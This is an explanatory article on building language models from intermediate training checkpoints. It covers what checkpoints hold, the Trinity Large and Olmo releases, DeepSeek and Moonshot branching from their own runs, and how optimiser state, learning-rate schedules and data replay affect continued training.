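# Building AI Models from Intermediate Training Checkpoints: Benefits, Risks and What the Derived Model Inherits

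## What is an intermediate checkpoint?

An intermediate checkpoint is a copy of an AI model that its developer saved before training ended. Training a large language model takes weeks or months, and developers save copies at intervals. They keep most of these copies only in case something goes wrong, and never use them again. But each copy is a working model, and anyone who has it can train it further in a way the original run did not, for example on medical text, in another language, or into a different kind of assistant. The copy is then called the parent checkpoint, the new model is a derived model, and the point in the original run where the copy was saved is the branch point.

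A derived model starts with what its parent had learned by the branch point and lacks anything the original run added later. The amount and kind of learning it lacks depend on the parent's stage of training.

### What the file holds

A language model consists of its weights, a very long list of numbers, and its architecture, the fixed design that sets how those numbers combine to turn text into a prediction. Training changes the weights but normally not the architecture, so a copy of the weights captures what the model has learned so far. A copy of Trinity Large, which the American startup Arcee AI trained around the end of 2025, takes up about 800 gigabytes, because the model has about 400 billion weights and each takes two bytes. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a mixture-of-experts model, in which most layers contain 256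 parallel sub-networks called experts and a router picks four of them for each piece of text. The model uses only about 13 billion weights at a time, but the file has to hold them all.

The weights are enough to run the model or to start training it on something new. Resuming the original run as if nothing had interrupted it also requires the state of the optimiser, the procedure that turns the model's errors into changes to the weights. This state is a record of recent updates. Trinity's developers used the optimiser Muon, which stores one running average per weight, for most of the network, and AdamW, which stores two, for the first and last layers. A checkpoint that includes optimiser state is therefore much larger than the weights alone.

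The run's position in the training data also matters, because without it the resumed run will repeat some text and skip other text. That position can be complicated to record. In the last phase of Trinity Large's pretraining, every processor drew its text from a buffer of several thousand documents, choosing one at random and continuing from where it had last stopped in that document. To resume the run exactly, developers would have to restore the buffer and the reading position in every document. Developers who publish checkpoints usually post only the weights.

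### Why developers save so many

Checkpoints let a training run resume after a hardware failure. Trinity Large was trained on 2,048 Nvidia B300 chips, which were so new that the team expected frequent failures. The run did have intermittent faults, which firmware updates fixed only gradually. An alarm went off whenever three minutes passed without a completed training step, and the engineers worked hard to make restarts fast. A restart goes back to the latest checkpoint, so the interval between checkpoints determines how much work a fault can erase.

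Training can also go wrong when the hardware works. The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* mentions sudden jumps in the training error, which in the worst case ruin a run. Trinity Large's main run had none, but the first few attempts failed in another way: the router drifted, some experts stopped receiving text, and the model stopped improving. Sirovatka and colleagues tried several repairs, each of which helped for a while, and then made six changes at once. One of them raised the number of ordinary layers without experts from three to six, so weights saved under the old architecture no longer fit. Going back to a checkpoint therefore helps much less with a bad design than with a bad stretch of training.

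Developers also use checkpoints to compare training recipes. When Arcee's team lengthened the context of its models (the amount of text a model can take in at once), it repeatedly adjusted the recipe and scored the resulting checkpoint on a test of finding facts in long documents. For Trinity Nano, a smaller model in the same family as Trinity Large, the score rose from 0.38 to 0.548 with longer training sequences, and to 0.864 after further changes to data and settings. In November 2026, the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence (Ai2) released five small models called Olmicro with checkpoints from throughout training, so that outside researchers could trace when an ability emerges or continue training from a checkpoint with a different recipe.

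### Tokens, loss and the learning rate

Developers identify how far into training a checkpoint was saved by the number of tokens the model had trained on. A token is a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. Trinity's vocabulary has 200,000 entries. On English web text, one token covers a little under five characters on average, and the number 1234567 splits into the three tokens 1, 234 and 567.

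In pretraining, the long first stage, the model predicts the next token of a very large body of text, over and over. At each position it assigns a probability to every entry in the vocabulary, and the loss measures how little probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

L = −(1/N) · Σ log p(next token | the text before it)

Here N is the number of predictions. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. After each batch of text, the optimiser moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest form, new weight = old weight − η · g, where g is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight and η is the learning rate. Each such update is called a step. Trinity Large trained on about 100 million tokens per step at first and 134 million after the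 first 4.9 trillion tokens, so a checkpoint at ten trillion tokens comes after roughly 87,000 steps.

A high learning rate gives fast progress, but the updates overshoot, and the weights keep bouncing around values that smaller steps would let them settle on. Developers therefore lower the rate near the end of a run, which is called learning-rate decay or annealing. Trinity's developers raised the rate over the first 2,000 steps and held it at its peak past the ten-trillion-token mark. They later lowered it to a tenth of the peak, and then to a twentieth while they extended the context. Loss usually falls noticeably during decay, so a checkpoint from just before it tends to look worse than you would expect from how far the run has progressed.

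### Pretraining, mid-training, post-training

Pretraining accounts for nearly all of the tokens a model trains on, and the mix of text changes along the way. Trinity Large trained on 17 trillion tokens in three phases, each with more code, mathematics and science than the last, and with better and more relevant documents in those fields. Many developers call the late stretch on selected data mid-training, but the term has no firm boundary, and Sirovatka and colleagues use it for the shift across all three of Trinity Large's phases.

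Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant or an agent. It combines fine-tuning on examples of the answers the developer wants with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and is trained to favor those that a checking program or a second model scores highly. Post-training uses little data compared with pretraining. Arcee AI reports 20 billion tokens of instruction tuning on the model card (the page describing a downloadable model) for *Trinity-Large-Preview*, the first assistant in the family. That is about a thousandth of the amount used in pretraining.

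### Four senses of "unfinished"

A checkpoint from midway through pretraining has trained on only part of the planned data. Developers tend to save their best data for the end, so the data the checkpoint missed may be more valuable per token than the data it was trained on.

A pre-decay checkpoint comes from before the learning rate began to fall. It will often be midway through pretraining as well, but the two conditions can separate. A developer who holds the rate constant until the last tenth of the run can save a pre-decay checkpoint that has trained on 90% of the data. One who lowers the rate gradually from the start has no pre-decay checkpoint worth the name, only copies that are decayed to different degrees. (What this means for further training is a matter of learning-rate schedules.)

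A model can also have completed pretraining but had no post-training. Given a question, such a model continues the text in whatever way its training data makes likely, which may be an answer or more questions.

Reinforcement learning also produces unfinished checkpoints, though it is hard to say when a run is finished because a developer can nearly always continue it. Ai2's *Olmo 3* is a clear example. In November 2025 the institute released Olmo 3 Think 32B, a reasoning model, as its flagship. It then resumed the same reinforcement-learning run for another 21 days on 224 processors and released the result in December as Olmo 3.1. This made the November model an intermediate checkpoint, even though its weights had not changed. The newer model gained more than 20 points on IFBench, a test of following instructions, and more than five on problems from the AIME mathematics competition.

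The term "base model" covers both pre-decay checkpoints and fully pretrained ones, since neither has gone through post-training. But they behave differently, and Trinity Large allows a comparison of the two within a single training run.

### One run as an example: Trinity Large

Arcee published four checkpoints from this run. The earliest, TrueBase, was copied at the ten-trillion-token mark, before learning-rate decay and without instruction data, according to Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*. The launch post, Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, explains the name by claiming that most "base" releases "have some instruction data baked in", but it gives no count to support "most". Base comes from the end of pretraining, and Preview and Thinking are assistants. MMLU-Pro, in the last column, is a difficult multiple-choice exam across academic subjects.

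| Checkpoint | Pretraining tokens | Release | What it has undergone that TrueBase has not | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrueBase | 10 trillion | January 2026 | – | 51.6% |
| Base | 17 trillion | January 2026 | 7 trillion more tokens, including the later data phases; learning-rate decay; context extension | 66.0% |
| Preview | 17 trillion | January 2026 | All that Base has; instruction tuning; a short stage of reinforcement learning | 75.2% |
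| Thinking | 17 trillion | April 2026 | All that Base has; instruction tuning with long written reasoning; reinforcement learning on agent tasks | 83.4% |

Only the first two scores come from the same test set-up, with five worked examples in the prompt, so the rise from Base to Preview and Thinking is approximate.

TrueBase trained only on data from the first phase. It branches off at ten trillion tokens, and the first phase ended either at that point, according to Arcee's launch post, or at about eleven trillion, based on the 13:4:3 ratio in the technical report. Its context window is 8,192 tokens, compared with 512,000 for Base.

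The gap between the two shows up mostly in mathematics, code and hard exam questions. Arcee AI's finished base model, *Trinity-Large-Base*, scores 65.2% on MATH500, a set of competition problems, according to its model card, while TrueBase scores 48.2%. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Base scores 91.4% and TrueBase 80.4%. Scores on tests of everyday common sense change little from TrueBase to Base. HellaSwag rises from 88.1% to 90.1%, and WinoGrande falls from 81.5% to 80.8%, which is within the margin of error. This is roughly what one would expect from later phases heavy in mathematics and code. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of the gain is due to decay, because decay, the new data mix and the seven trillion extra tokens all came between the two checkpoints.

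The Base model was trained on some instruction-style data, although Arcee states on the model's card that it has had no instruction data. The data for context extension, about 117 billion tokens, included FLAN, a collection of tasks written as instructions, along with instruction-style mathematics and code. Sirovatka and colleagues added these to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. The card is also inconsistent about context length. It lists 512,000 tokens and, further down, a limitation to 8,000 that matches the TrueBase card word for word.

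TrueBase branched off before context extension, so the claim of "no instruction data" fits it better. The claim is still narrower than it may seem, because TrueBase has probably trained on a fair amount of text written as questions and answers, though not to teach it to be an assistant. The developers' data partner, DatologyAI, generated more than eight trillion tokens of synthetic text for the pretraining corpus, partly by rewriting web pages in that form. Neither TrueBase nor Base has had safety training, and Arcee warns of this on both model cards.

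Preview and Thinking both descend from Base, but it is less clear whether Thinking also descends from Preview. Arcee's chief technology officer, Atkins (2026), writes in *Trinity-Large-Thinking* that Preview came out at the end of January as a light first version, and that two more months of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning led to Thinking on 1 April. At the January launch, the company described Preview as an early checkpoint and said a reasoning version was still in training. That makes Preview sound like an unfinished Thinking, but the later model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, names Base as the parent, which would make Preview a sibling. The difference matters when tracing a fault in Thinking, because a fault that arose in Preview's post-training could have passed to Thinking through the weights only if Preview was its ancestor.

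### Ways to derive a model

Outsiders can take any of these checkpoints as a parent, and they have five main ways to make something new from it:

- Continued pretraining gives the parent more text to predict, usually from a different mix, such as legal documents or a language that the original data neglected.
- Fine-tuning uses far fewer examples, chosen to show a particular task or manner of answering.
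- Reinforcement learning rewards the parent's own successful attempts, so it needs a parent that succeeds at least now and then.
- Merging combines the weights of two or more checkpoints, most simply by averaging them number by number, and generally requires that they share an architecture and a common ancestor.
- Distillation trains another model, often a smaller one, on the parent's outputs, so that behaviour passes on even where no weights do.

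A model can come about in several of these ways at once. Preview's fine-tuning data included instructions written by stronger "teacher" models, so Preview descends from Base through its weights and, to some degree, from those teachers through its data.

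## Who releases unfinished checkpoints, and what has been built on them?

Developers who publish intermediate checkpoints mostly do so to let other people study training. The best-documented models built from intermediate checkpoints come from companies branching off their own runs, though a company may mention this in only a sentence or two of a long technical report. Outsiders can also build on another developer's unfinished run, but those cases are poorly documented, and some of the evidence is hearsay.

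### Checkpoints for research

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released up to 150 intermediate checkpoints with its early models GPT-J and GPT-NeoX, according to the survey of open models in *LLM360* (2023). With Pythia, a family of models from 2023, the checkpoints became a main purpose of the release. Its developers wanted models of every size to train on the same text in the same order, and researchers to be able to match each checkpoint to the exact data used to train it. According to *Pythia* (2023), they found no earlier suite that met all their conditions. If a Pythia model can reproduce a passage, a researcher can look up when the passage appeared in training and test the checkpoints from before and after.

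Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints. Eleven come from the first 512 steps, at steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512. The other 143 come from every thousandth step. Each step covers 2.1 million tokens, according to *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), so the later checkpoints are about 2.1 billion tokens apart in a training run of 300 billion.

That is a short run by current standards, and researchers who want larger or better-trained models often use Ai2's OLMo series. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) compares language models with recordings of human brain activity. The team chose the 7-billion-weight OLMo 2 because they knew of no better open model under 10 billion weights with enough checkpoints. The earliest checkpoint comes after one billion tokens, and the main training stage ends at about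 four trillion.

Olmo 3 continues the practice. Its 7-billion-weight model has checkpoints from step 0 to step 1,413,814 of the first training stage, or about 5.9 trillion tokens, and more from two later stages. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) used checkpoints from all three stages, in places at intervals of 1,000 steps or less. Most such studies run the checkpoints without training them further. For example, *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) took seven checkpoints from the first stage of Olmo 3, inserted a pattern representing a concept such as "volcanoes" into the model's internal activity, and examined what the model could report about it. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared the order in which nine models from the Pythia, OLMo and LLM360 families acquire their skills.

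Ai2 presents the Olmo 3 release as a way to customise the model by stepping in at any stage of development, and its Apache 2.0 licence allows modified versions and commercial use. Ai2 estimates that in some cases 82% of a training effort goes into exploratory work instead of the final model, and it argues for openness partly because sharing such work spares other laboratories from repeating it. The estimate comes from Ai2's internal research and does not measure how useful a final run's checkpoints are to others, because those checkpoints belong to the other 18%.

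LLM360, an open-model project now based at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, has moved from a similar research purpose towards a practical one. Its first model, Amber, has seven billion weights and was trained on 1.3 trillion tokens. The developers released the optimiser states along with the weights. *Crystal* (2024) justifies releasing checkpoints as a way to let people who cannot pay for pretraining do research on training. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes a 70-billion-weight model, calls continued training "a key open source production scenario", and the developers published the full training history to support it.

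The newest release in the series, *K2-Horizon* (2026), came out in November with six models, the largest with 375 billion weights. For all but the smallest, the developers held the learning rate constant to the end of pretraining and averaged the last few checkpoints instead of decaying it. Every checkpoint saved during the pretraining of these five models is therefore pre-decay, like Arcee's TrueBase.

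Apertus, a Swiss project under ETH Zürich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre CSCS, requires anyone downloading its final models to first accept an acceptable-use policy (Xu, Turki and colleagues, *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, 2026). The major intermediate checkpoints are in the same repositories, so the same condition applies to them. AMD, the chip maker, published checkpoints from every major stage of its Instella-MoE model in September 2026, and its team encourages others to reproduce, audit and extend them (*Instella-MoE Technical Report*, 2026).

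Other developers are more guarded. The chip company Cerebras posted unfinished copies of its 13-billion-weight Cerebras-GPT on Hugging Face, the website where most developers share open models. On the page for these copies, *Intermediate Checkpoints*, Cerebras warns that they are "not fully trained". Further down, it allows users to fine-tune and deploy Cerebras-GPT models but advises more safety testing first. That passage covers the whole family, and it is unclear whether Cerebras meant to include the unfinished copies. The developers of Huginn, who post as tomg-group-umd, restrict their in-training checkpoints to analysis and give no reason.

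Some developers release no intermediate checkpoints. In the Hugging Face thread *Intermediate Pretraining Checkpoints?*, RylanSchaeffer asked the Chinese company DeepSeek for those of a model with 16 billion weights. The full reply was "We don't have plans for this release."

| Release | Weights | Intermediate checkpoints | Use the developer permits or advises |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Pythia* | up to 12 billion | 154 per model, counting the untrained and final ones | Scientific analysis |
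| *LLM360 K2* (2025) | 65 billion | 140, of which 120 from the first stage and 20 from the second | Study, replication and extension |
| Olmo 3 | 7 and 32 billion | Many from each stage of base training | Any, including new models (Apache 2.0) |
| *Instella-MoE Technical Report* | 16 billion | From six stages, pretraining to reinforcement learning | Reproduction, audit and extension |
| Apertus 1.5 | 8 and 70 billion | "Major" ones, plus one for each post-training stage | Any within the acceptable-use policy (Apache 2.0) |
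| *K2-Horizon* | 0.9 to 375 billion | 380 in all, 36 to 70 per model | Any (Apache 2.0) |
| Cerebras-GPT | 13 billion | Number not given | Research; deployment after more safety tests |
| Huginn | about 4 billion | Number not given | Analysis only |

### Developers who branch off their own runs

DeepSeek has built on its own unfinished checkpoints. Its 2024 programming model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, comes in two sizes, one with 236 billion weights and a "Lite" version with 16 billion. In *DeepSeek-Coder-V2*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024) started from a checkpoint of the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V2 that had trained on 4.2 trillion tokens, and they trained it on six trillion more. The finished DeepSeek-V2 trained on 8.1 trillion tokens, so the larger coder branched off just past the halfway mark. The Lite version also branched off at 4.2 trillion tokens, about three quarters of the way through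 its parent model's 5.7-trillion-token run.

The six trillion tokens were 60% source code, 10% mathematics and 30% ordinary text. The code came from 1.17 trillion tokens collected from GitHub and the web, covering 338 programming languages, so the model must have trained on it about three times. The ordinary text came directly from DeepSeek-V2's training data. After this stage, the team extended the context to 128,000 tokens, fine-tuned the model on instructions, and used reinforcement learning on about 40,000 code and mathematics problems.

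Zhu and colleagues give one reason for starting from an existing checkpoint: to keep the model's understanding of ordinary language strong. The earlier DeepSeek-Coder had been trained from scratch on a mix that was 87% code. This explains why the team wanted a general-purpose parent model, but not why they took it halfway through its training, since the finished DeepSeek-V2 would have understood ordinary language at least as well.

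The results compare the coder with its finished relative after both had gone through post-training:

| Test | DeepSeek-V2 Chat | Coder-V2 | V2-Lite Chat | Coder-V2-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 79.7 | 83.9 | 48.1 | 61.2 |
| Arena-Hard (difficult user requests) | 41.6 | 65.0 | 11.4 | 38.1 |
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 78.1 | 79.2 | 55.7 | 60.1 |
| AGIEval (human entrance exams) | 61.4 | 60.0 | 42.8 | 28.7 |
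| TriviaQA (factual recall) | 86.7 | 82.3 | 65.2 | 59.5 |
| NaturalQuestions (factual recall) | 53.4 | 47.5 | 35.5 | 30.8 |

The coder is better at reasoning and worse at recalling facts at both sizes. On the larger model, most differences outside Arena-Hard and factual recall are small, which fits the team's description of general performance as "comparable". The coder scored 90.2% on HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, close to the 91.0% scored by OpenAI's GPT-4o at the time. But the code and mathematics tables leave out DeepSeek-V2, so they don't show how much the extra training added to those skills.

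Zhu and colleagues attribute the Lite model's lower scores on factual questions to a relatively smaller amount of web data. I doubt that the amount fully explains them.

The coder's parent checkpoint had trained on 4.2 trillion tokens of DeepSeek-V2's data, and 30% of the next six trillion tokens, or 1.8 trillion, came from the same data. The coder therefore saw six trillion tokens of that data in total, slightly more than the 5.7 trillion on which the finished Lite model trained. However, ordinary text made up a smaller share of its training, and the 4.2 trillion tokens of code and mathematics may have overwritten some facts. The explanation that the coder saw less of DeepSeek-V2's data fits the larger model better, because its finished relative had trained on 8.1 trillion tokens.

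Zhu and colleagues don't report a run that started from the finished DeepSeek-V2 and trained on the same six trillion tokens, so we can't tell how the early branch point affected the result. Comparing the two models in the table doesn't settle this, because they also differ in data, post-training and total training, which was 10.2 trillion tokens for the coder. The team compared the old and new code collections by training small models with one billion weights on them, but it reports no similar comparison for the choice of parent.

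The saving in compute over training from scratch is clearer, since training the coder on 10.2 trillion tokens would have taken about 70% more compute than the six trillion it used. But starting from the finished parent would also have taken six trillion, so the early branch saved no compute over a late one if DeepSeek was going to complete DeepSeek-V2 anyway. It could have saved time, because work on the coder could begin while the parent was still training. It also left out 3.9 trillion tokens of general training that a programming model may not need. Both are plausible motives, though Zhu and colleagues mention neither.

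Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, branched much later in the run. Its Kimi K2 is a text model with about a trillion weights that trained on 15 trillion tokens, and Kimi K2.5 extends it to images and video. Most of *Kimi K2.5* (2026) calls the parent Kimi K2, but the team writes in the pretraining section that joint training on text and images continued from a "near-end Kimi K2 checkpoint" for about 15 trillion more tokens. The paper doesn't give that checkpoint's token count or explain why the team chose it over the final one.

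Moonshot AI's own experiments favored introducing images earlier than it did with K2.5. The company compared introducing them at the start of training, halfway through, and after 80% of it, keeping the total amount of text and image data fixed and using a larger share of images the later they came in. The early start did best on all three visual measures. On visual reasoning it scored 43.8, against 40.7 for the halfway start and 39.0 for the late one. K2.5's language model, however, had trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens of text before its first image, about half of its total training. Giving it images from the beginning would have required repeating the pretraining of a trillion-weight model. Reusing the checkpoint avoided this, and the experiments suggest the loss in quality was modest.

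The Apertus team had a similar task but started from finished models instead. It added images and audio to Apertus 1.0 models that had completed their learning-rate decay, even though it had published intermediate checkpoints from the same runs. Xu and colleagues name two design decisions that they based on dedicated experiments, how to turn images into tokens and how to order the training stages, but they don't include the choice of parent model.

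Meta says it trained smaller Llama 4 models by distillation from Behemoth, a much larger member of the family that was itself still in training. The smaller models learned from Behemoth's predictions and did not reuse its weights. This allowed Meta to deliver them without waiting for Behemoth to be finished, though further training might have improved the predictions they learned from.

Branching is also common inside post-training, where runs are shorter. For the largest K2-Horizon model, the developers used reinforcement learning to train five specialists from one checkpoint at the end of mid-training, one each for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions. Merging the five into a single model took a few minutes. For the models with 3.7 and 7 billion weights, they started the coding specialist from a checkpoint that had already trained on mathematics,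 and found that this worked better than starting from the mid-trained base. This is one of the few cases here where a developer reports comparing two parent checkpoints.

Moonshot AI also used intermediate checkpoints in training Kimi K2.5, which can split a task among several copies of a model, with one copy coordinating the others. During reinforcement learning, the team updated only the coordinator and used fixed intermediate checkpoints for the other copies. If all the copies had been learning at once, it would have been hard to tell which of them had caused a good or bad result, and training could have become unstable.

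### Outsiders who build on early releases

An outsider pays nothing for the pretraining behind either an intermediate checkpoint or a finished open model. The finished model usually performs better from the start, so the reason to choose the earlier checkpoint is that it lacks the later training. A company adapting a model to its own documents, for example, may prefer one without a developer's late-training data mix or instruction examples. Arcee intended Trinity TrueBase for such companies.

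The clearest example outside language models is NoobAI-XL, an image generator reportedly built on an early release of Illustrious, a model for anime-style pictures. An "early release" can be a checkpoint from the middle of a training run or a version that the developer considered complete and later trained further, as happened with Olmo 3. In either case, the makers of NoobAI-XL could start without waiting for later versions of Illustrious, and their model was not shaped by the choices made for those versions.

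TinyLlama, a small open language model, is sometimes mentioned as a similar case. Chat models based on its interim checkpoints appeared before pretraining had finished, but these were early releases from the TinyLlama project itself. Cursor, a programming-tool company, built its commercial product Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5.

It is hard to tell whether models built on intermediate checkpoints are rare. Many developers store these checkpoints as labelled versions inside the finished model's repository, as with Apertus 1.5, K2-Horizon and Olmo 3. A derived model's page on Hugging Face usually names the parent repository but not the version, so a model built on a half-trained Olmo 3 would look the same in the listings as one built on the final weights. TrueBase and the Cerebras checkpoints have their own repositories, so their descendants are easier to find, provided that their makers named the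 parent.

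## How is training continued from a half-trained checkpoint?

To continue from a half-trained checkpoint, a developer loads the weights, restores or rebuilds the optimiser state, chooses a learning rate and a data mix, trains, and lowers the rate again at the end. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the learning rate, because the original developer set it for a run that the new developer is leaving partway through.

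### Weights and optimiser state

The new run has to keep the parent's architecture and normally its vocabulary too, since every token has its own weights. Loading the checkpoint is then simple, but the restarted run rarely continues the old one exactly. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), which describes adapting a speech-recognition model to three languages, treats every restart as a new experiment. It explains that two jobs of 20,000 steps generally don't equal one job of 40,000, because a restart can rebuild the optimiser, the schedule and the position in the data differently.

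The optimiser state matters because of how Adam and its variant AdamW compute an update. Leaving out small corrections, the rule is:

new weight = old weight − η · m / √v

Here η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the recent slopes of the loss with respect to that weight, and v is a running average of their squares. The average m sets the direction of the step, and v scales its size. In *Understanding Quantization of Optimizer States in LLM Pre-training* (2026), researchers trained a model with 60 million weights while randomly skipping updates to one of the two averages. Skipping updates to v gradually worsened the final loss, while skipping updates to m destabilised training much more.

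A developer who has only the weights must start the optimiser's two averages from zero. Small experiments have produced conflicting results on whether this makes the model worse. They measure perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better. In *When Is Availability-Aware Training Worth It?* (2026), a GPT-2 model restored from a full checkpoint matched an uninterrupted run exactly. Dropping the AdamW state raised perplexity by 0.76 when interruptions were short and frequent, and by 0.32 when they were long. But in *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026), a model with 31 million weights averaged 23.27 over seven runs with a reset optimiser, better than the 23.92 it averaged with a preserved one. Both models are tiny, so neither result is strong evidence about a run of trillions of tokens.

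The effect of resetting the optimiser probably fades in a long run. Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, reset it at every change of dataset because downloaded models often come without the optimiser's state. In their runs at a constant learning rate, the loss jumped at each reset and recovered immediately. The optimiser's running averages depend mostly on recent steps, which would explain the quick recovery. With the AdamW settings in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026), which describes a family of open Japanese models, the average of the gradients (m) mostly reflects the last ten steps or so, and the average of their squares (v) the last twenty.

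Adam can also cause loss spikes in the middle of a run. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) traces them to v, which can keep shrinking after the slopes have begun to grow. The optimiser then divides by too small a number and takes too large a step. In *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the developers of Ling, a model with about 300 billion weights, distinguish narrow spikes, which last a few steps and do little harm, from wide ones, which can push test scores close to random guessing. They skip the affected update, return its data to later batches at random, and lower the learning rate if the spike persists.

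### Two schedules and what they leave at the branch point

Many well-known open models up to 2024 followed a cosine schedule. After a short warmup, the rate at step t of a run planned for T steps is:

η(t) = η_min + ½ · (η_max − η_min) · (1 + cos(π · t / T))

With the floor η_min at a tenth of the peak, the learning rate has fallen to 87% of the peak a quarter of the way through the run, 55% at the halfway point and 23% at three quarters. The rate at a mid-run checkpoint therefore only makes sense as part of a decay that ends at step T. Following the old curve to its end only makes sense if the new run should also stop there. Otherwise, the new developer can hold the current rate or warm it up again.

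Under warmup-stable-decay, or WSD, the rate rises over W steps, stays constant until step D and then falls:

η(t) = η_max · t / W, for t up to W

η(t) = η_max, for t between W and D

η(t) = η_max · f((t − D) / (T − D)), for t between D and T

The function f starts at one and ends at zero or a small floor. For LLM-jp-4 it is f(x) = 1 − √x, which falls steeply at first and reaches 29% of the peak halfway through the decay. Before step D, the learning rate does not depend on T. A developer can therefore continue from any checkpoint in the stable phase at the same rate and decide later how long to train. Liu and colleagues chose WSD because their total token budget might change during the run.

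This flexibility doesn't appear to reduce quality. In the tests that preceded LLM-jp-4, long WSD decays beat cosine on loss and on Japanese and English tasks in a run of about two trillion tokens. *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) compared a variant of WSD with separately tuned cosine runs on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. The largest gap in loss was 0.006.

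An outsider can keep the same learning rate only if the developer publishes it, as Arcee AI did for *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal*. The model has 26 billion weights, of which it uses three billion at a time, and Arcee saved this checkpoint after 8.8 trillion tokens, just before the learning rate began to decay. The model card gives a learning rate of 0.0002 for Adam and 0.001 for Muon, the two optimisers also used to train Trinity Large. Anyone using the same optimisers and a similar batch size can start at those values. The checkpoint has already trained on a fair amount of mathematics and code, but not on the richer mix that Arcee kept for the decay. Arcee warns that it is unsuitable for chat or general use without further fine-tuning. The card shows 61 downloads in a month and one fine-tuned descendant, so few people seem to have used it.

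The learning rate may also explain why DeepSeek's coding model branched off early. Ibrahim and colleagues write that DeepSeek chose a checkpoint from before the learning rate had decayed so that the rate would continue smoothly into the new run, but this is an outside interpretation.

### Warming the rate up again

The 2024 experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues are the usual reference for continuing training after a cosine schedule. The researchers trained a model with 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English text collection, and lowered the learning rate to a tenth of its peak. They then continued training on either 300 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a newer English collection, or 200 billion tokens of German web text.

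Holding the learning rate at its floor of 0.00003 preserved the most of what the model had learned from the Pile, but the model learned German less well than under any other setting. Raising the rate and letting it decay again gave clearly better results on the new data than holding it at either the floor or the old peak. A higher new peak led to faster learning but more forgetting. The length of the warmup hardly mattered after 50 billion tokens, though without any warmup the loss spiked at the start.

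Some of the forgetting came from raising the learning rate. When the team continued training on the Pile, so that the data did not change, raising the rate to its old peak still increased the Pile loss by up to 0.1. When they switched to SlimPajama, the Pile loss rose by 0.35. If the two effects simply add up, the higher rate accounts for a little under a third of the initial increase and the new data for the rest.

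Wen and colleagues suspect that a long stretch at low learning rates harms the model and that a short decay, as in WSD, avoids this. They dispute that the later increase in the rate is the cause. They trained models with 600 million weights on 50 billion tokens under either a cosine or a WSD schedule, then trained each on 50 billion more under either schedule. The models that started on WSD ended with lower loss whichever schedule came next, although they too had gone through a decay and a sudden return to a high rate. The experiment doesn't identify what changed inside the model.

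Both teams started from the end of a run with a cosine learning-rate schedule. If Wen and colleagues are right, a checkpoint from the first half of such a run should degrade much less, because it has spent little time at low learning rates.

A developer who doesn't know the right learning rate can look for it with short trials. In *Thomson* (2026), on adapting existing large models for national use, the developers ran brief pilots at several peak rates for each model size and chose the rate with the lowest stable loss. They then decayed the rate in proportion to 1/√t, which, like WSD's constant phase, doesn't require an end point set in advance. Over the last 20% of the run, they lowered it linearly to its minimum.

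### Mixing old data with new

A model trained only on new data gets worse on the old data. The usual remedy is replay, mixing some of the original training data into the new data. Ibrahim and colleagues kept the total number of tokens fixed, so each replayed token took the place of a new one. In the table, lower loss is better.

| Share of replay | Pile loss after SlimPajama | SlimPajama loss | Pile loss after German | German loss |
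|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.44 | 2.50 | 3.56 | 1.11 |
| 1% | 2.26 | 2.50 | 2.83 | 1.12 |
| 5% | 2.23 | 2.51 | 2.57 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 2.21 | 2.51 | 2.46 | 1.13 |
| 25% | – | – | 2.33 | 1.16 |
| 50% | 2.16 | 2.54 | 2.24 | 1.22 |
| Trained from scratch on both datasets | 2.17 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 1.25 |

Before the switch to new data, the model's loss on the Pile was 2.17. Even 1% replay prevented about half of the forgetting after training on German and two thirds of it after training on SlimPajama, with almost no effect on performance on the new data. A larger change of data needs more replay. With 25% replay, the German model had the same average loss as a model trained from scratch on both datasets, and the extra training took 200 billion tokens instead of 500 billion.

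However, models with similar average loss can still score very differently on a particular test. The team repeated the English experiment with a model of ten billion weights and 5% replay. The continued model came within 0.02 of the retrained one in average loss and within 0.3 points in average test accuracy. But on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the continued model scored 28.8% and the retrained model 37.8%. The team suspects that the limited amount of training data caused this gap, though both models trained on 600 billion tokens in total.

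Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *EvoLM*, tested replay on a narrower goal. They took a model with a billion weights that had trained on 160 billion tokens of educational web text, trained it on 50 billion more with varying shares of mathematics, fine-tuned it, and scored it on grade-school word problems. The model solved 19.3% of the problems without replay, 16.2% with 1.6 billion replayed tokens, 21.0% with 8 billion, and 15.2% with 16 billion. Qi and colleagues recommend a replay share of "around 5%", but the best score came at 16% (8 billion of the 50 billion tokens). The scores also fall, rise and fall again as replay increases, which looks more like noise than an optimum. It is safer to conclude that the extra mathematics helped, because the model solved only 6% without the 50 billion tokens.

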